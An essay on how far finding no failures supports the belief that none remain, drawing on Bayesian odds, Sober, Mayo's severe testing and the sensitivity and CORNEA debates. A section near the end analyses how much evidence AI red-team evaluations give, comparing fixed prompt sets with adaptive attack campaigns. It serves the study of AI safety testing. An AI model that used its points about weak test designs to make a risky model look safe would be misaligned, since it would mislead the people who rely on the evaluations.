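# Whether finding no failures supports the belief that none remain

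## What a clean record is, and four claims it might support

People usually test a thing to learn whether it works. Engineers run programs on test data, drug companies give medicines to volunteers, cryptographers attack one another's ciphers, and mathematicians search for numbers that disprove a conjecture. When they find no failures, they tend to conclude that there are none. Philosophers have long argued about that inference, and statisticians and reliability engineers have quantified parts of it.

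An imaginary hospital has a program that calculates a patient's dose from the age, weight, kidney function and current medicines that a doctor enters. Before the hospital switches it on, a pharmacist picks 1,000 prescriptions at random from last year's files, works out each dose by hand and compares it with the program's. All 1,000 agree. What may the hospital now believe about the program?

### Terms

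A failure is a case in which the thing tested does something it should not, whether or not anyone has seen it. For the hospital, that means any patient for whom the program returns a dose it should not. What the program should do depends on a standard, which can itself be wrong. Hillel Wayne, a writer on software, points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that even a proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do, and that the specification may be wrong or incomplete. If the hospital's dosing table has a misprint, and the program and the pharmacist both follow the table, they will agree on a dose that harms the patient, and comparing their answers will not reveal the failure.

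A clean record is a body of tests or searches that found no failure, so it exists only if somebody has looked. The philosopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Someone who never looks for tracks has almost no chance of seeing any, whether or not a bear has come by, so not having seen them is no evidence that bears stayed away. Likewise, a drug does not have a clean record if nobody has studied its side effects.

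The two main ways to build a clean record are random testing and search. Random testing means trying cases drawn by chance from those that will arise in use. The pharmacist did roughly this, though last year's patients may differ from next year's. Search means looking for failures where the searcher thinks they are likely, such as with a newborn, a patient who weighs 250 kilograms, or a weight typed in pounds. Red-teaming, which is common in computer security and AI development, is a search by people or programs playing the adversary. Because a random sample resembles ordinary use, it gives evidence of how often failures occur there. A thousand fruitless attacks do not translate directly into a failure rate, since the cases tried in a search are not typical of ordinary use.

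Detection probability is the chance that a given test or search would find a failure if there were one. Suppose the program gets the dose wrong for every infant under three months, and one prescription in 500 is for such an infant. One random test then has a detection probability of 1 in 500. A thousand random tests have a detection probability of about 86%, because the chance that they all miss is (499/500)^1000, or about 14%. A pharmacist who deliberately enters a single newborn will almost certainly find the failure. Now suppose the failure occurs only with two medicines that one patient in a million takes together. A thousand random tests then have a detection probability of about 0.1%, and a searcher who would never think of that pair has almost no chance of finding the failure.

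### Four claims

The hospital might draw any of four conclusions from its 1,000 matching doses.

1. The tested cases are sound: the program gave the right dose for those 1,000 prescriptions.
2. The failure rate is below some figure: of the prescriptions that will come up in use, fewer than, say, one in 200 will get a wrong dose.
3. No failure of a named kind exists: the program never gives a wrong dose to an infant under three months.
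4. No failure exists at all.

The claims rise in strength, though only roughly, since a program could be perfect for infants and still fail adults every day.

The claim about the tested cases is closest to what the pharmacist saw, but it still rests on assumptions. The hand calculations have to be right, and the program has to give the same dose if the same patient's details are entered again. Most dosing software does this, but a chatbot may not, because its output depends partly on chance. And if the pharmacist learns next week that the comparison tool marked every pair of doses as a match, whether or not they agreed, the record no longer supports the claim, even though nobody has found a wrong dose. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater.

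A claim about the failure rate covers patients nobody has tested, but it allows for some failures. A hospital that writes 200,000 prescriptions a year, with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, will give about 20 wrong doses a year and can still truthfully say that its rate is far below one in 200. The rate also depends on how the program is used, so it may change if the program is moved to a children's hospital, even with the same code.

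Naming a kind of failure changes which tests count. If one prescription in 500 is for an infant under three months, then about two of the pharmacist's 1,000 prescriptions were for infants that young, so the hospital has only about two direct tests of the claim about infants.

The claim that no failure exists is the most fragile of the four, since a single bad case makes it false, even one that no doctor will ever enter. Many users don't need this claim unless an adversary chooses the cases, because an attacker who knows one input that causes a failure can enter it every time.

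Much of the disagreement about clean records comes from people switching between these claims. An example appears in the comments under a blog post by the mathematician John D. Cook, who had argued that when people look for something and do not find it, they have unusually strong evidence that it is at least rare. A reader replied with a box of a million marbles, each black or white. Someone draws 1,000 marbles, putting each one back, and sees no black. If the box has no black marbles, that result is certain. If it has exactly one, the probability of the result is still 0.999. The reader concluded that the draws are very close to no evidence that black marbles do not exist. Cook answered that the draws support a different statement, that the box probably holds fewer than 3,000 black marbles. Both were right, because Cook was defending a claim about a rate and the reader was attacking a claim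 that there are none. Another comment illustrated the same gap with disease. When told that "nobody" has an illness, an ordinary listener thinks of fewer than one person in six billion, while a statistician may mean less than a few percent.

In the psychology paper *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu and colleagues (2017) distinguished two inferences people can make when an event fails to appear: that it is possible but has not happened yet, or that it never happens. Their experiments varied how much people should have expected the absence, on the theory that a surprising absence should carry more weight.

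### Rain on a tin roof, and a storm on Jupiter

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is the usual warning against trusting a clean record. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* traces the phrase to an 1895 dispute among geologists over how certain foreign boulders had reached England. Some thought glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth thought it more likely that Danish pirates had brought them, perhaps as anchors, and asked where the heap of debris was that such a large glacier should have left at its edge. Thomas Sheppard replied with the phrase, which he credited to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself used missing evidence to argue against a different theory, that the sea had once covered the land. He said the sea should have left traces in innumerable places, and those traces were missing.

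Later users have mostly kept the warning and dropped Bell's exception. Carl Sagan applied the warning to intelligent life on other planets, and in 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, applied it to the weapons that UN inspectors had not found in Iraq. Logicians had their own version of the warning. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) points out that the argument from ignorance has counted as a fallacy since John Locke, and that logic textbooks still list it as one.

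Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, thought it was a mistake to call every argument from ignorance a fallacy. In *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995), he set out to separate the reasonable uses from the fallacious ones. In one of his examples, a person sitting under a tin roof hears no rain and concludes that it is not raining. In another, a person has no evidence of a storm on Jupiter and concludes that there is no storm there. On the surface, both arguments have the form "I have no evidence that p, therefore p is false", but only the first is any good.

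The two arguments differ in an unstated premise, which Stephens sets out in Walton's terms. Under the tin roof, if p were true, I would have evidence of it. Adding that premise makes the argument a valid deduction by modus tollens: if p then evidence; no evidence; so not p. If I am standing in a garden without a telescope, the premise is false, because I would have no evidence of a storm on Jupiter even if there were one. The detection probability is close to one under the roof and close to zero in the garden.

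Most clean records fall between these two extremes. The pharmacist's 1,000 prescriptions would probably have exposed a failure affecting every young infant and would almost certainly have missed one affecting a patient in a million, so neither premise is true of "a failure" in general. Cook objects more simply that the slogan would be correct with "proof" in place of "evidence". Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is excellent evidence that none remain. But scientists also knew the coelacanth only from fossils, and thought it had been extinct for 65 million years until a fisherman caught one in 1938.

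### Dijkstra's remark

Programmers have their own form of the warning. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". People often quote the line alone, but Dijkstra presents it as a corollary to an argument about size.

Dijkstra's university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. The circuit will also perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications during its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users want all of them to be right. Dijkstra added that the problem is worse for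 large programs. If each of N components has a probability p of being correct, the probability that the whole program is correct is something like p^N. With 1,000 components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

The remark is true of the claim that no failure exists, provided the tester treats the program as a black box and cannot try every case. It doesn't hold for the cases that were tested, because, as Wayne observes, a multiplication that comes out right has no bug. Sometimes those are all the cases anyone cares about. For example, there are only about seven million dates within 10,000 years of today, and a computer can run a date function on each of them.

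Testers can rule out a named kind of failure if it covers few enough inputs to try them all, or if they can combine testing with a proof. In the method Wayne describes, they divide the inputs into classes, prove that a program that is right for one member of a class is right for every member, and then test one member of each class. If someone could prove from the hospital's code that the dose of a certain drug depends only on which of six weight bands and four grades of kidney function the patient falls into, 24 tests would show whether the code ever gets that drug's dose wrong. This is close to Dijkstra's own remedy, which was to use the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

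Dijkstra's remark is beside the point for claims about failure rates. No sample proves that a rate is below one in 200, but people who make such claims are not usually offering proof. A lecture slide from the University of Washington calls the remark "accurate, but largely immaterial", because the purpose of testing is to build confidence, even where safety is at stake. This leaves open how much confidence a given set of tests should build, and in which claim.

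### Bayes' theorem in odds

Bayes' theorem is the standard tool for working out how far evidence should move a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. Suppose that 100 hospitals each have a dosing program, and that 20 of the programs mishandle young infants. A tester runs the same search on every program. The search exposes the failure in 16 of the 20 faulty programs and never raises a false alarm. That leaves 84 programs with a clean record, of which 80 are sound and 4 are faulty.

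Before the search, the odds that any one program was sound were 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. For a program with a clean record they are 80 to 4, or 20 to 1. The clean record has multiplied the odds by 5. The 5 comes from comparing how probable a clean result is on each hypothesis. A sound program always gives one. A faulty program gives one 4 times in 20, which is one time in 5. A clean result is therefore 5 times as probable if the program is sound, and this number is the likelihood ratio. In general:

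posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability (here expressed as odds) that a claim has before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is what it has afterwards. The rule follows from the more familiar version of the theorem, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence and the upright bar means "given". Write the same equation for not-H, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

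P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Stephens stresses that an observation can make a hypothesis more probable and still leave it improbable, which people often miss if they don't keep the two factors apart. Suppose the 100 programs come from a careless supplier, and 95 mishandle infants while 5 do not. The same search exposes 76 of the 95 and misses 19, so a program with a clean record has odds of 5 to 19 of being sound. The search multiplied the odds by 5, as before, but a hospital using a program that passed should still expect it to be faulty.

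The likelihood ratio also depends on which two hypotheses are being compared. A thousand draws without a black marble are about 23,000 times as probable if all million marbles in the box are white as they are if 10,000 of them are black. If the alternative is instead that only one marble is black, the ratio is 1.001.

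## When failing to find a failure is evidence that there is none

The likelihood ratio for a clean record depends mostly on how often the same search would find nothing if there were a failure. The philosopher Sober (2009) worked out this relationship in *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, using a case from evolutionary biology in which searches often miss what is there.

### Sober's missing fossils

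Two living species that look somewhat alike might share an ancestor, or their lines might have begun separately. If evolution proceeds by small steps, common ancestry guarantees that animals with a form intermediate between the two species once lived. Under separate ancestry, a line might still have passed through the intermediate form, with probability q. If intermediates existed, a search turns up a fossil of one with probability a. This detection probability is usually low, because few animals fossilise and people dig up few of the fossils.

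Sober uses the Law of Likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1965. Under this law, an observation favours whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The law leaves out prior odds, so it covers only what the evidence contributes.

| | Common ancestry | Separate ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of finding an intermediate | a | qa |
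| Probability of finding none | 1 − a | 1 − qa |

A find favours common ancestry by a/qa, which is 1/q. A fruitless search favours separate ancestry by (1 − qa)/(1 − a).

If q is 0.2, a find favours common ancestry by a factor of 5 however poor the search was, because a cancels. The weight of a fruitless search does depend on a. Finding nothing favours separate ancestry by a factor of only 1.008 when a is 0.01, but by 8.2 when a is 0.9. This factor is above 1 whenever a is above zero and q is below one, so "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. Sober's charitable reading is that absence of evidence is often such weak evidence that calling it none does little harm.

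### The same ratio for a test

A tester compares two hypotheses, that some failure exists and that none does. If the search never raises a false alarm, q, the probability that it reports a failure when none exists, is zero. The likelihood ratio favoring no failure after a clean result then simplifies to 1/(1 − a), where a is the probability that the search reports a failure when one exists.

| Detection probability (a) | Factor by which a clean result favours "none" over "some" |
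|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no evidence) |
| 0.1 | about 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The tester who exposed 16 of 20 faulty dosing programs had a detection probability of 0.8, which gives the factor of 5.

Finding one failure refutes the hypothesis that there are none, whatever the prior odds were and however poor the search was, because it would be impossible if that hypothesis were true. Unless the detection probability a is exactly 1, a clean result is possible whether or not there is a failure, so it can only shift the odds. An essay on the website Read the Sequences explains why the two results change the probability by such different amounts. The prior probability is the average of the probabilities a person would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, so a likely small change in one direction balances an unlikely large change in the other.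 Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its program has a failure, and orders a search with a detection probability of 0.1. There is a 5% chance that the search finds a failure and the hospital becomes certain of it. Otherwise, the hospital's probability of a failure falls from 50% to about 47%.

False alarms make a reported failure weaker evidence. If the tester wrongly reports a failure in one sound program out of 100, and the search has a detection probability of 0.9, a report is 90 times as likely when the program has failures as when it has none. That is strong but not conclusive evidence of a failure. Somebody can usually confirm the report by entering the same patient again and checking the dose by hand. A search that finds nothing can't be checked so quickly, because nobody knows which case to look at again.

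Sober's table also uses the same value of a for both hypotheses once an intermediate exists. Sober admits in a note that this is a simplification, since common ancestry might imply many more intermediates, which would be easier to find. Failures are also easier to find when there are more of them. If a search has a 10% chance of finding any one failure, and a program has ten unrelated ones, the search has a 65% chance of finding at least one. A clean result then favours "none" over "ten" by a factor of 2.9, but "none" over "one" by a factor of only 1.1. Finding nothing is therefore better evidence that a program doesn't have many failures than that it has none.

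In another note, Sober says that investigators should use the fuller description of what they observed. A search that finds no intermediate fossils often finds other fossils, and those may favour either hypothesis. Likewise, a pharmacist who saw no wrong doses, but saw a dozen that were right only because the program rounded them down at the last step, shouldn't report only that there were no failures.

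### Random tests and deliberate searches

With random testing, a tester can calculate the probability of detecting a failure without knowing what it looks like or where it is. If the failure affects a fraction f of the cases that arise in use, n random tests will find it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a failure that affects one prescription in 500, a thousand clean tests raise the odds that no such failure exists by a factor of about 7.4, and two thousand by about 55. For a failure that affects one prescription in a million, a thousand clean tests raise those odds by a factor of only 1.001.

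In a deliberate search, finding a failure depends on thinking of the case that triggers it, and hardly at all on how often that case occurs. A pharmacist who thinks of entering a newborn will find the infant failure even if the hospital sees one newborn a year. Patients may take the dangerous pair of medicines every day, but a pharmacist who never thinks of that pair will still miss the failure.

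This affects how much evidence further testing can add. Suppose the hospital thinks that if the program has a failure, it is equally likely to be one the pharmacist would certainly find or one the pharmacist would never find. The detection probability is then 0.5, and a clean search favours "none" by a factor of 2. The factor stays at 2 even if the same pharmacist repeats the search in the same way a hundred times. With random tests, every further clean case adds a little evidence against any failure that arises in use, including kinds nobody has imagined. For rare failures, though, the amount is so small that a good guess about where to look is more useful than a million random cases.

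### Strevens's objection

The even split in that example was the hospital's opinion, and another hospital might have chosen nine to one. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) uses such disagreements to reply to Sober. He calls evidence objective to the extent that investigators agree on the probabilities that determine its strength. On his reading, the slogan means that absence of evidence is not objective evidence of absence, and science officially counts only objective evidence.

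Everyone agrees that no expedition will find the fossil of an animal that never lived. But the chance of missing an animal that did live depends on its habitat and habits, what ate it, how its remains might have fossilised, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists disagree about all of these, so they will assign different values to *a*.

Strevens argues that disagreement about a doesn't matter once a fossil is found, even though a is also the chance of finding it. If the question is whether the intermediate animal existed, its fossil is conclusive for any a above zero. If the question is common ancestry, a cancels, leaving 1/q. After a fruitless search, scientists can agree on which way the evidence points, but not on whether the animal never existed or they haven't looked nearly hard enough.

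This implies that no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence that something doesn't exist, unless the searchers had covered every place it could be. Strevens calls this "a rather extreme doctrine" and says he aims to interpret the slogan, not to defend it.

Strevens's objection is too extreme for most testing. Engineers can plant known failures in a program and count how many a search finds, which palaeontologists can't do with extinct animals. People also don't have to agree on the exact strength of the evidence. If one engineer thinks the detection probability is 0.9 and another thinks it is 0.99, they disagree about whether a clean result multiplies the odds that there is no failure by 10 or by 100, but both accept at least 10, and that may be enough for the decision they face. The objection is strongest where a reasonable person could put the detection probability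 near zero, which is usually possible for the claim that no failure of any kind exists.

### Brewer's objection

Brewer instead objects that Sober's analysis gives too little weight to absence, because scientists rely on missing evidence even where nobody had good reason to expect any. His example is the start of plate tectonics, which geologists date anywhere from about 4 billion years ago to less than 1 billion. Some kinds of rock, such as blueschist, seem to form only where one plate slides beneath another. With a few possible exceptions, geologists have found these rocks only from the last billion years. The geologist Robert Stern takes their absence from older strata as evidence that the plates were not moving then. Yet a billion years is a long time for a rock to survive, so the detection probability looks low and, on Sober's analysis, the absence should count for very little.

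Brewer defends Stern on practical grounds. Once someone treats the gap as evidence, other geologists have to explain it. Some have suggested that the young Earth was hotter and recycled its crust faster, destroying the blueschist. Others think plates could move in those conditions without forming blueschist. Researchers can investigate both ideas, which they might not have done if everyone had dismissed the gap.

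Stern argues that the detection probability is higher than it looks. The abundances of the various rock types rise and fall together over time, which he says would not happen if erosion had destroyed most of them, because erosion should affect each type differently. He also notes that other traces of moving plates survive from about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, so the younger traces from the gap that followed should have survived too. Either argument would fail if some unusual event had wiped out every type of rock in one period. But both are attempts to raise a, as Stern needs to do under Sober's formula.

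Brewer is probably right that nobody would have made these arguments without first taking the gap seriously. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't make weak evidence any stronger. Brewer says scientists should act as if the hypothesis were true while they test its assumptions. A geologist who does this with a false hypothesis may waste some fieldwork, but a hospital that acts as if an untested program has no failures may give patients the wrong doses.

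### Severe tests

Philosophers in another tradition ask how hard a test was to pass. Karl Popper held that scientists learn by trying to refute their theories, and that a theory earns credit only by surviving severe tests. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks he was right about this but never properly explained what makes a test severe. In *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), she says that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough. Mayo (2006) also says that Popper's followers prefer hypotheses that have withstood severe criticism but feel they must deny that such criticism is reliable, which leaves their preference unsupported.

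In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) proposes that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim passed a test that probably would have found it false if it were false. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) quotes two versions of her principle that apply directly to cases where no failures were found. In the first, finding no flaws is poor evidence for a claim if the method was "practically incapable of finding flaws". In the second, finding few or no flaws is evidence for the claim if the method was highly capable of finding them.

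When a search produces no false alarms, the severity of a clean result equals the detection probability, a. Sober's ratio is 1/(1 − a), which also rises with a, so Mayo's and Sober's measures rank any set of such searches in the same order. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) draws a similar connection for positive results. It divides the chance that a test detects a real effect by the chance that it signals an effect when there is none. It calls this ratio only "severity-like" because Mayo also considers which specific error a test probed, which a single number leaves out.

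Mayo also shows that a negative result can rule out a large problem without ruling out a small one. In her example, someone takes 100 measurements to test whether the mean temperature of a body of water is above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The average has a standard error of one degree, and the tester concludes that the mean is above 150 only if the average is at least 152. Suppose the average is 151, a negative result. If the true mean were 153, the average would have been above 151 about 98% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the mean is below 153. But it is poor evidence that the mean is below 151, because a true mean of 151 would have produced a higher average only half the time.

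The two approaches disagree about whether evidence depends on results that could have occurred but didn't. In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), Mayo discusses an example from the statistician Richard Royall, who defended the Law of Likelihood. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. That card is certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and has a probability of 1/52 if the deck is normal, so it favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Any other card would have favoured a different trick deck just as strongly. Royall accepts this, and says people are right to keep believing the deck is normal because the trick deck was so improbable beforehand. Mayo gives the trick-deck hypothesis a severity of zero, because anyone who waits to see the card before naming the trick is bound to find "support" for one.

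Clean records raise the same problem when testers choose what to report after seeing the results. Suppose the dosing program gets 2% of doses wrong in every group of patients, and the pharmacist sorts 1,000 prescriptions into 50 groups of 20. About 33 groups will show no wrong doses by luck. The pharmacist picks one of these and announces that the program is sound for women in their forties with asthma. By the Law of Likelihood, 20 correct doses favour "no failures in this group" over "2% wrong" by a factor of 1.5, regardless of when the pharmacist chose the group. For Mayo the timing is crucial, because a pharmacist who chooses after seeing the results is almost certain to find a clean group.

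A Bayesian can fairly reply to Mayo that a factor of 1.5 is weak evidence anyway, and that the wrong doses in the other groups raise the prior probability that this group has some too. But someone who reads only the announcement doesn't know about the other groups and so can't make this correction. That is a good reason to insist, as Mayo does, that testers disclose how they selected their results.

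Mayo's approach has its own gap because it gives hypotheses no prior probabilities. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, which Mayo distinguishes from how probable the claim is. If a search with a detection probability of 0.8 finds no fault in a program from the careless supplier, the program has passed a fairly severe test but is still probably faulty. The hospital can only learn this from the supplier's history.

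Severe tests of a theory's separate claims also support the whole theory less strongly than they support each claim. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) reports a criticism that a theory made up of many local claims is always less likely to pass every test than to pass any one of them. The claim that no failure exists has a similar problem. Suppose 50 good tests each check for a different kind of failure and leave a 1% probability that it remains. If the kinds are independent, the probability that at least one remains is about 40%. Mayo accepts that at any stage scientists have severely tested only limited aspects of a theory.

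### Red-teaming AI models

AI companies usually test a model with hostile prompts before they release it, and report how often it produced something harmful. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) used likelihood ratios to work out how strongly a test that finds no harm favors the hypothesis that the model's risk is acceptable over the hypothesis that it is elevated. The probability that a test procedure draws harm out of a model with elevated risk is q1, and the same probability for an acceptable model is q0. An acceptable model may still do harm occasionally, so q0 is generally above zero.

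If n independent trials all find nothing, the result favours "acceptable" by a factor of [(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]^n. For a single trial, this is Sober's formula in different notation. Kaur reports these factors in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, so three bits are a factor of 8.

| Procedure that finds nothing | q1 | q0 | Factor favouring "acceptable" | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
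| One adaptive campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Five adaptive campaigns | 0.9 | 0.85 | 7.6 | 2.92 |

Kaur's rates are illustrative and don't describe any real red team, but they show how much the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between q1 and q0. If one campaign that would break 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones finds no failure, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 of the fixed prompts finding none. Five campaigns that would break 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones provide less evidence than that single campaign, even if all five find nothing. If a team breaks every kind of model 90% of the time, its failure to break one is no evidence that the model is safer than the rest.

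Companies often report only an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked, which does not show this gap. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise the same figure for a different reason. The quantity it estimates depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, what resources the attackers had, and what the testers counted as success. If one method of attack succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, the first succeeded more often in that experiment but may not be the better attack. They also point out that people traditionally used red-teaming to learn a system's weaknesses and which attacks worked, and only later to produce rates.

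An adaptive campaign counts as one trial in Kaur's formula, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the reply to the last. If an expert starts from a mistaken idea about where the model is weak, a hundred prompts may all fail for that one reason. Counting each prompt as a repetition of the whole campaign would give 317 bits instead of 3.17. To get a second trial, testers have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

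Even fixed prompts may not be independent, because their writers often produce many variations on one template. Using a standard correction from survey statistics, Kaur shows that if prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur also gives a real example of confusion over whether to count prompts or responses. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate from these figures what share of the sampled responses were harmful.

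Fixed sets of hostile prompts are also neither random tests nor searches. They don't resemble ordinary use, as a random sample would, and testers can't adjust them in response to earlier results, as an adaptive red team can adjust its prompts. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Without some further assumption, finding no failures on such a set puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. Kaur notes that the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

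How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator then needs a clean result that raises the odds that the model is safe to 100 to 1. Telling a harm rate of 1% from a rate half as high would take 915 independent prompts. For a rate of 0.01% it would take about 92,000, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for larger sets of prompts. A procedure that separates risky models from acceptable ones more sharply would also help, as the campaign in the table does, but developers would have to estimate both of its rates. To estimate q1, they need a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous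 capability. Estimating q0 is harder because it takes a model they already know to be acceptable.

### A clean sheet against one observed harm

Kaur also claims that when harm is common enough, finding no harm is stronger evidence than finding one. With 520 prompts, and comparing a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5%, finding no harm provides 3.78 bits of evidence and finding one provides 2.77.

These figures are correct, but both favour the safer model. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harms, and one with a 0.5% rate should produce two or three. A single harm is fewer than expected at either rate, and it favours the lower rate by a factor of almost 7. Finding no harms favours the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. So Kaur is comparing stronger reassurance with weaker reassurance, though a reader could easily take the claim to mean that finding no harms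 outweighs bad news. Kaur does say elsewhere in the paper that a single harm starts to favour the safer model once the higher rate exceeds a certain level, which is about 0.27% for 520 prompts.

"One observed harm" here means one harmful answer and 519 harmless ones, and the reassurance comes from the harmless ones. Changing a single answer from harmless to harmful always counts against the model, by a factor of about 2 in this example.

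In a narrow range of harm rates, between about 0.13% and 0.27%, a record with no harms is stronger evidence for the model than a record with one harm is against it. At 0.2%, a record with no harms gives 0.75 bits of evidence in the model's favour and a record with one harm gives 0.25 bits against it, both too little to change many minds. For rarer harms, the record with one harm is the stronger evidence. At 0.001%, it gives almost a full bit, while a record with no harms gives 0.004 bits.

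All of this is possible only because both hypotheses allow some harm. In Sober's fossil case, too, finding nothing can be stronger evidence than finding a fossil. If q is 0.2, this happens when a is above 5/6. It can't happen when q is zero, because then a find is conclusive. Kaur's finding of no harm can therefore support the claim that a model's harm rate is nearer 0.5% than 1%, but it can't establish a rate of zero, which one confirmed harm would refute.

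Kaur treats existence separately, comparing a model that can produce a certain harmful output under some method of attack with a model that can't produce it under any. If a procedure has a 1% chance of a false positive, a harm that testers can reproduce favours "can" by a factor of about 100. Kaur puts the ratio for a clean result at about 1, however many prompts the testers try. That is right for fixed prompts and a very rare harm, but too pessimistic about a good search. If a campaign would draw the output from nine out of ten models that can produce it, a clean campaign favours "can't" by a factor of 10. But "any method of attack" includes methods that nobody has invented yet. A team may be able to show that it breaks nine out of ten models with known weaknesses, and still have no idea how often it would break a model whose only weakness is of a kind the team has never seen.

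## Whether tests say anything about cases that were not tested

Tomorrow a doctor will enter a patient whom the pharmacist has never checked. Suppose the program is going to get that patient's dose wrong. The pharmacist's 1,000 doses would still have matched, because they belong to other patients. It is then hard to see how the matches could be evidence that tomorrow's dose will be right. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument:

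1. Evidence supports a claim only if the evidence would have been different had the claim been false.
2. If some untested case were a failure, the tests would still have come out clean.
3. So clean tests do not support the claim that no untested case is a failure.

More tests don't help, because the second premise holds for whichever cases remain untested. The argument also applies well beyond testing. It implies that a thousand harmless loaves of bread are no evidence that the next loaf is harmless. Hardly anyone believes that, but both premises look reasonable.

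### Nozick's sensitivity condition

The best-known source of the first premise is Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), in which he tried to distinguish knowledge from lucky true belief. Melchior's *Sensitivity and inductive knowledge revisited* states the condition in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. A person who believes p by some method knows p only if, in the nearest worlds where p is false and the person uses the same method, they do not come to believe p. The nearest worlds are those that differ least from the actual one. Philosophers call a belief that meets this condition sensitive.

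Nozick similarly required that the evidence would not hold if the hypothesis were false. A comparison tool that marks every pair of doses as a match therefore provides no evidence that two doses match, because it would give the same result if they differed.

### A burned fawn and a dropped needle

The philosopher Stephen Wykstra introduced a very similar condition in 1984, in a debate about the existence of God. William Rowe had described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and suffers for days before it dies. However hard we look, we can see no good that would justify God in allowing this. Rowe inferred that there probably is no such good, and so no God.

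Wykstra replied with the Condition Of ReasoNable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA. It says that people are entitled to say "it appears that p" only if they can reasonably believe that, if p were false, their situation would probably be different in some way they could notice. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, illustrate it with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses and gets ready to use it. The needle would look the same with viruses on it, so the doctor isn't entitled to say even that it appears clean. Wykstra thought Rowe was in the doctor's position, because God's reasons would be as far beyond us as a parent's are beyond a baby.

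Rowe did not contest the principle, but he and others argued that its condition was met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* recounts how they used the parent analogy to support the opposite conclusion. They argued that a loving parent who could make a suffering child understand the reasons would do so, and that God can. The two sides disagreed about a detection probability, the chance that people would see God's reasons if there were any.

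Wykstra requires a good reason to think the search would have found what it was looking for if it were there. Daniel Howard-Snyder, another philosopher in the debate, requires only that the searcher have no good reason to doubt this. A hospital that has never measured how well its pharmacist finds failures might meet Howard-Snyder's condition but not Wykstra's. Wykstra's rule is safer for decisions about patients, because a hospital can easily have no reason to doubt a search simply because it never checked how well the search works.

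Wykstra at first claimed that suffering was no evidence against God. He later called that claim "reckless" and held only that the evidence was too weak to justify atheism. *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA* adds that, even if Wykstra is right about our failure to find God's reasons, the suffering itself may be strong evidence against God.

### McBrayer's objection

Justin McBrayer objected in 2009 that CORNEA would rule out induction, reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Merlussi and Miranda quote two of his examples in *What's wrong with the counterfactual-based objection to CORNEA?* In the first, he holds a lottery ticket and believes he will lose because he knows the odds of winning are one in a million. In the nearest possible world where he wins, everything he knows beforehand is the same. In the second, it is three o'clock and he believes his son Patrick is asleep,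 because Patrick almost always naps from two to four. In the nearest possible world where Patrick is awake, things look no different to McBrayer. If CORNEA is right, he has no evidence for either belief.

Wykstra and Perrine replied that McBrayer had misread the word "would" as referring to what happens in the nearest world where the claim is false. They require instead that the evidence have a probability below 0.5, given that the claim is false. They also apply this condition only to evidence strong enough to move a reasonable person from a probability of 0.5 to at least 0.99.

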